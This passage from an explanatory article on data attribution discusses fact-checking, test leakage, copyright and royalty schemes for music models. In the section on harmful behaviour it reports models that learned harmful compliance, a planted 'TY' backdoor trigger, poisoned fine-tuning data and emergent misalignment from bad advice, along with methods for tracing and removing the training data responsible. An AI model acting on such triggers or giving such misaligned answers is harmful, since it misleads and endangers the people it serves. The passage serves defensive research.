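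This result shows that a fine-tuning example can state a fact without being needed to produce the answer, even when examples about other facts are needed. The models may still have learned these facts from text that stated them, either unlabelled sentences or the Wikipedia text used to pretrain mT5. None of the removal experiments changed the pretraining data.

The size of the real gap in pretraining is still unknown. Chang and colleagues found that the labelled sentences moved their model less than TrackStar's choices did, but they measured this effect only for one extra step at the end of training. TrackStar's ranking also had room to improve, since its results on the largest model were still getting better as the compressed gradients grew longer. Chang and colleagues stopped at 65,536 numbers per passage because the index for C4 already took 87 terabytes. The log-odds might not fix TrackStar,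 which scored only 0.13 on the functions with distractors after both changes, possibly because normalising the gradients still favours short documents.

The same uncertainty affects a finding about scale. Chang and colleagues report that TrackStar ranked statements of the fact higher as models grew from 154 million to eight billion parameters, and as each model trained longer. They conclude that better models rely more on documents that actually state a fact, which brings influence and support closer together. This makes sense, because a model that can recall Alemayehu Shumye depends less on guessing from his first name. But TrackStar is an imperfect estimator, and its retrieval score might also rise if gradients became easier to interpret in better models. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to remove statements of the same facts from the pretraining data of small and large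 models, and compare how much each model's recall of those facts drops.

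## Which relation fact-checking, debugging and credit to authors require

The relation people need depends on why they are tracing a model's output. Someone who wants to know whether Ilse Varga grew up in Vienna needs a document that supports the statement. A developer who wants the model to stop guessing "Vienna" for every composer needs the documents that influenced the guess, such as the concert calendar. Some questions also depend on *presence*, meaning only that the model trained on the document.

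| Question | What it requires | Error if someone uses another relation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is this statement true? | Support from a reliable source | Trusting a false statement because the training data repeat it |
| Did the model copy this work? | Presence and close resemblance | Treating a work that shaped the output as one that the model copied |
| Did the test questions leak into training? | Presence and close resemblance | Calling a test clean because the leak did not change the score |
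| Which data caused this behaviour? | Influence | Blaming a harmless document or missing a harmful one |
| Whom should the developer pay? | Disputed | Paying the wrong person |

### Checking a statement

A fact-checker can use any reliable page that makes the same statement as the model. It doesn't matter how the model learned the statement or whether it trained on that page. Word search usually finds such pages better than influence methods do, as the fact-tracing experiments showed.

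But support from the training data can mislead. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, fine-tuned three chat models on 900 ordinary examples and 100 false ones, in which Na, the symbol for sodium, replaced Ag, the symbol for silver. The models then repeated the error on 80% to 87% of test questions. Anyone who checked the models' answers against this training set would find many documents that agreed. An influence method should return the same documents, because they caused the error. A fact-checker therefore needs independent grounds for trusting a source, and has no special reason to look for one in the training data.

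Influence can also make a true answer look unfounded. TrackStar's top passage for van Scheltema's native language, for instance, gave only his birthplace.

### Copied works and leaked tests

Han, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity* that copyright analysis focuses on the similarity between two works. For example, SOCAN (2026), which represents songwriters and music publishers in Canada, announced in September that it had sued the AI music company Suno, alleging that Suno's outputs "replicate" its members' songs. An influence score couldn't establish that an output replicates a song, because a song might slightly affect thousands of outputs without sounding like any of them.

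Resemblance alone isn't enough either, since two songwriters can independently write the same short melody. Developers who know what is in their training data can test for copying directly. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026) describes such a test of MusicGen, a model that generates music as a sequence of audio tokens. MusicGen's makers gave it excerpts from its training data and counted exact and partial token matches in its continuations. Such a test may miss copying that happens only when a user requests a song with a written description.

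Developers measure a model's ability on questions it should not have trained on. To check for test-set leakage, they search the training data for those questions and close variants. Exact matching misses paraphrases and can raise false alarms when many tests share the same instructions.

Measuring how much a leak raised a model's test score requires estimating influence. Suppose a developer adds a random half of the test questions to the training data, and the model then answers 80% of that half correctly and 62% of the other half. The leak raised accuracy on the added questions by about 18 percentage points, because the two halves otherwise differ only by chance. If the model had answered 62% of both halves correctly, the leak would have had no measurable effect, but the developer would still be wrong to describe the added questions as unseen.

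### Finding the source of harmful behaviour

A developer who wants to remove an unwanted behaviour has to change the data that produced it. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* proposes a method for finding those data, called RepT (representation gradient tracing). It describes each example by two vectors from one layer of the model:

1. The hidden state at the last token of the prompt, which summarises the prompt.
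2. The gradient of the loss with respect to the hidden state at the first token of the response. This gives the direction in which the hidden state would have to change to make the response likelier.

RepT joins the two vectors and scores a training example by its cosine similarity to the query. Other gradient methods use the gradient with respect to the parameters, which has far more entries and takes longer to compute.

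In one test, the researchers mixed 250 harmful examples with 4,750 ordinary ones and fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on them. On average, 98.8% of the 250 examples RepT ranked highest were harmful, compared with 24.0% for the next best method. In another test, 5% of the examples contained the trigger "TY" and taught the model to respond badly to it. There, 99.8% of RepT's top 250 examples were correct, while no other method exceeded 7.2%.

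These figures measure retrieval. The main experiments include models fine-tuned only on the ordinary examples, but none retrained without the examples RepT found. Llama-2-7B responded harmfully to 0.5% of harmful requests after training on the ordinary examples alone, and to all of them after training on the mixture. Removing the examples RepT found would therefore probably prevent most of the harmful responses, unless the few harmful examples it missed were enough to teach the behaviour.

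The trigger test was also easier than the backdoor experiment on science questions, in which harmless examples with the same trigger phrase caused errors in representation similarity. In the trigger test, every example with the trigger was harmful, so a method that only matched similar prompts could have done well. RepT's gradient vector might help it reject harmless examples that look similar, but this test can't show whether it does.

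### Whether removing the data changes the behaviour

Other researchers have retrained models to test their rankings, often on *emergent misalignment*. This happens when fine-tuning on one narrow kind of harmful data, such as bad medical advice, makes a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects too. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, then removed a fifth of them in several ways. For comparison, it also used WildGuard, a classifier that rates how harmful a text is. Each result averages 12 training runs:

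| Examples removed | Share of misaligned answers |
| --- | --- |
| None | About 45% |
| Random fifth | Almost unchanged |
| Highest influence scores | About 40% |
| Lowest influence scores | Almost 55% |
| Most harmful according to WildGuard | No significant change |
| Least harmful according to WildGuard | About 47% |

The influence scores were informative, since removing different fifths of the data moved the result in opposite directions. WildGuard's ratings were much less useful. All the examples were bad advice, so how harmful a text looked was a poor guide to how much it affected the result. In a second experiment, half the data was good advice. WildGuard separated good from bad almost perfectly, and better than the influence scores did, but filtering by influence still worked at least as well. Jiao and colleagues report a similar result on a smaller scale. In one setting, removing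 30 examples chosen by a gradient method made a retrained model safer than removing 30 chosen by WildGuard.

But the effect was modest. Removing the most influential fifth of the examples would still leave a model that gave misaligned answers 40% of the time. Even training on only the lowest-scoring examples produced a misaligned model.

One explanation is redundancy. Epifano (2026), in *Correct, Don't Delete*, tested deletion without relying on any attribution method. The experiment mixed 6,849 bad medical answers with as many ordinary chat examples, so it was already known which examples were bad. After fine-tuning on the mixture, 28.5% of the model's coherent answers to a standard set of test questions were misaligned. Epifano then either deleted a random share of the bad answers or replaced them with correct answers to the same questions:

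| Share of bad answers changed | Misaligned after deletion | Misaligned after correction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A quarter | 26.8% | 19.5% |
| A half | 26.3% | 14.1% |

Deleting a quarter of the examples had no clear effect, although every deleted example was bad. The remaining examples could teach the same behaviour, just as one of two identical documents can replace the other. Correcting examples also trains the model toward the opposite behaviour. Each figure averages only three training runs, but correction also worked better than deletion with a second model and with examples of bad financial advice.

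Some behaviours may not depend on any small part of the fine-tuning data. Epifano cites a 2026 study in which Lee and colleagues deleted the 10% or 25% of documents that attribution methods ranked highest for each of seven OLMo 3 behaviours. For six of the seven, this worked no better than deleting random documents. Lee and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning brings out these behaviours rather than teaching them. If so, an accurate influence method would find no small group of documents to remove.

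### A similarity method that passed the test

Finding the cause of a behaviour requires evidence of influence, but a similarity method can sometimes supply candidates. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* studied a harmful behaviour that nobody had planted. OLMo 2 7B normally refused harmful requests, but after preference training it often complied if the request included a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. Each preference training example contains an accepted and a rejected response, and the model learns to favour the accepted one.

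The researchers traced the behaviour in four steps:

1. Collect prompts on which the model refused before preference training and complied afterwards.
2. Subtract the average hidden state of each refusal from that of the compliant response, and average the differences into one vector.
3. For each training example, subtract the average hidden state of the rejected response from that of the accepted one.
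4. Rank the examples by the cosine similarity between their difference and the vector from step 2.

Removing the top 30,000 of about 378,000 examples and repeating the preference training reduced the rate of harmful responses by 63%. A gradient method and a language model judge achieved smaller reductions, though both did better when the researchers removed the smallest number of examples. Swapping the accepted and rejected responses in the top 30,000 reduced the rate by 78%, which fits Epifano's finding that correcting data can work better than deleting it.

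The subtraction in step 3 probably explains much of the success. A search for text resembling the harmful requests would also return examples in which the accepted response was a refusal, which teach the right behaviour. Subtracting the rejected response gives these examples a negative score. *Concept Influence* (2026) also found that methods based on a direction in the hidden states could outperform influence functions when the fine-tuning data covered subjects close to the test questions.

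### The case for paying by resemblance

If a company pays authors whose works resemble an output, the authors can check the payment by comparing their works with the output. The comparison costs little and doesn't require access to the model. Payment would also follow roughly the standard people use to judge copying.

However, the model may have learned little from the work whose author is paid. In the invented example, payment based on word overlap would go to whoever wrote the page about Ilse Brandt, even though that page made the correct answer less likely. Han and colleagues cite evidence from music that similarity agreed poorly with influence on average, although the two measures agreed on the most influential tracks. Some tracks that resembled an output had a negative effect on it. Payment based on similarity could also reward imitators. If a hundred singers copied one singer's style,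 all their recordings might resemble an output that the model had learned to produce mainly from the original singer's.

Resemblance in wording also misses an author's style. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* tested this with a small language model trained on old books. The researchers generated text in the style of a book, took one training step on the 20 passages that each method ranked highest, and measured how much the text's probability changed:

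| How they chose the 20 passages | Average change in the text's probability |
| --- | --- |
| Random | 43% |
| TrackStar | 61% |
| BM25 | 104% |
| Gecko, a text embedding model | 259% |
| Bidirectional gradient method | 471% |

On encyclopedia text, BM25's top-ranked passage had more effect than any other method's. A fact may come mostly from one passage that shares its words, while style probably comes from many passages with different words. The measure counts changes in either direction, so some of the top-ranked passages may have made the text less likely.

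### The case for paying by influence

Influence comes closer to what people usually mean by a contribution, because it asks what the model would have produced without the author's work. But some of a work's influence has little to do with any particular output. Han and colleagues fine-tuned four music models on 30,000 ten-second segments and scored every segment for each of 480 generated pieces. After putting the scores on a common scale, they divided each one into three parts:

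$$z_{it} = z_i^{\text{global}} + z_{i,c(t)}^{\text{group}} + z_{it}^{\text{specific}}$$

Here $z_{it}$ is the score of segment $i$ for piece $t$. The global part is the segment's average score over all the pieces. The group part is its average score over the cluster $c(t)$ of pieces with similar scores, minus the global part. The specific part is the rest of the score.

Suppose a segment scores 6 and 4 for two pieces in one cluster, and 1 and 1 for two pieces in another. Its average score is 3 overall and 5 in the first cluster. The first piece's score of 6 is therefore the overall average of 3, plus 2 for the cluster, plus 1 for the piece itself. Someone who paid by the full score would pay mostly for influence that the segment also had on other pieces.

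With plain gradient similarity, the global part accounted for 11% to 40% of the variation in scores, depending on the model, compared with 0.2% expected by chance. With TRAK it was only 1% to 4%. To test whether the global part was real, Han and colleagues removed the tenth of segments with the highest global scores and retrained. In all four models, this made the generated pieces less likely than removing random segments did, though only by about 0.1% to 1.9% per token. The segments' authors therefore contributed a little to everything. The scores don't determine whether to pay them a share for every output or one fee for training.

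Instability is a more serious problem. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *What's a Credit Worth?*, fine-tuned an audio model on the catalogues of 22 artists, then retrained it 22 times, leaving out a different catalogue each time. They compared the actual effects on 200 generated pieces with estimates from EK-FAC and D-TRAK. The two methods ranked contributions about equally well, but their scores differed in scale by a factor of about 1,000. Dividing a fixed sum in proportion to the scores would cancel a factor common to all the artists, but it would not correct the scores of the 6 artists under EK-FAC and 3 under D-TRAK for whom a higher score tended to mean a smaller contribution.

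Zhang and colleagues built this unreliability into a formula for the royalty rate:

$$\text{rate} = \frac{1}{\alpha} \cdot \frac{\text{Cov}(\hat a, a^*)}{\text{Var}(\hat a)}$$

Here $\hat a$ is the measured contribution, $a^*$ is the true contribution, and $\alpha$ is how strongly the artist dislikes unpredictable income. They limit the rate to between 0 and 1. The fraction is close to 1 if the measurement is accurate and close to 0 if it is mostly noise. If the noise has 20 times the variance of the true contribution, roughly what they found for the median artist, the fraction is 1/21. With $\alpha = 2$, the rate is then about 2.4%, so nearly all of the artist's pay would come as a fixed fee.

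At most one of the 22 catalogues had attribution precise enough for royalties to be better than a fixed fee. Each catalogue had only one retrained model, so some of the noise may have come from retraining instead of the attribution methods. The formula also assumes that someone wants pay to follow contribution. In the same economic model, a platform that cares only about profit prefers a fixed fee no matter how accurate attribution becomes.

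Duplicates also complicate payment, because a scheme based on leave-one-out influence would pay nothing to the owners of two identical documents, while one based on Shapley values would reward an owner for uploading a second copy. Developers may also have a financial reason to keep payments low. Using a small language model, Keating, Torp and colleagues (2026) found in *FU-AUTHOR* that influence-based payments to authors can fall while the model keeps writing in their style.

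Logging what a system uses for each output avoids some of these problems. *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs* (2026) distinguishes such logs from estimates of influence and from searches for resemblance. If a user supplies a recording and asks for a matching bass line, the system can log exactly which recording it used and who owns it. The log doesn't cover what the model learned from its training data, so it can't replace the other two methods.

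### What existing music schemes pay for

In September 2025, the Swedish music rights society STIM launched a licence for AI companies. According to Euronews (2025), the companies pay a mix of licensing fees and revenue shares, and artists receive an upfront payment when companies train on their works. STIM divides the payment for training equally among all works in the licence, so it depends on whether a work is present. Payment for outputs goes to "the specific works that influenced the output", which an attribution provider such as Sureel identifies. CISAC's *STIM launches world’s first collective AI music licence* also describes this attribution in terms of influence.

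STIM calls attribution "relatively new and untested". Where it proves unreliable, STIM will instead distribute the money according to how the AI service used the works in its training data. Zhang and colleagues recommend a similar arrangement, with fixed payments where influence estimates are too noisy.

SOCAN (2026) announced in July that it would explore attribution with Musical AI. SOCAN Magazine's *SOCAN is exploring new technology to protect music creators* describes the technology as identifying when a creator's work "has been used" to create an output. "Used" could refer to influence, resemblance or a recorded input, and the choice would affect who gets paid. Under a resemblance measure, a songwriter could collect royalties for an output that the model learned to make from other people's songs. Royalties could also go to a songwriter whose work had no effect on the output if the measure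 of influence were noisy. In either case, the songwriter could not detect the error from the payment alone.
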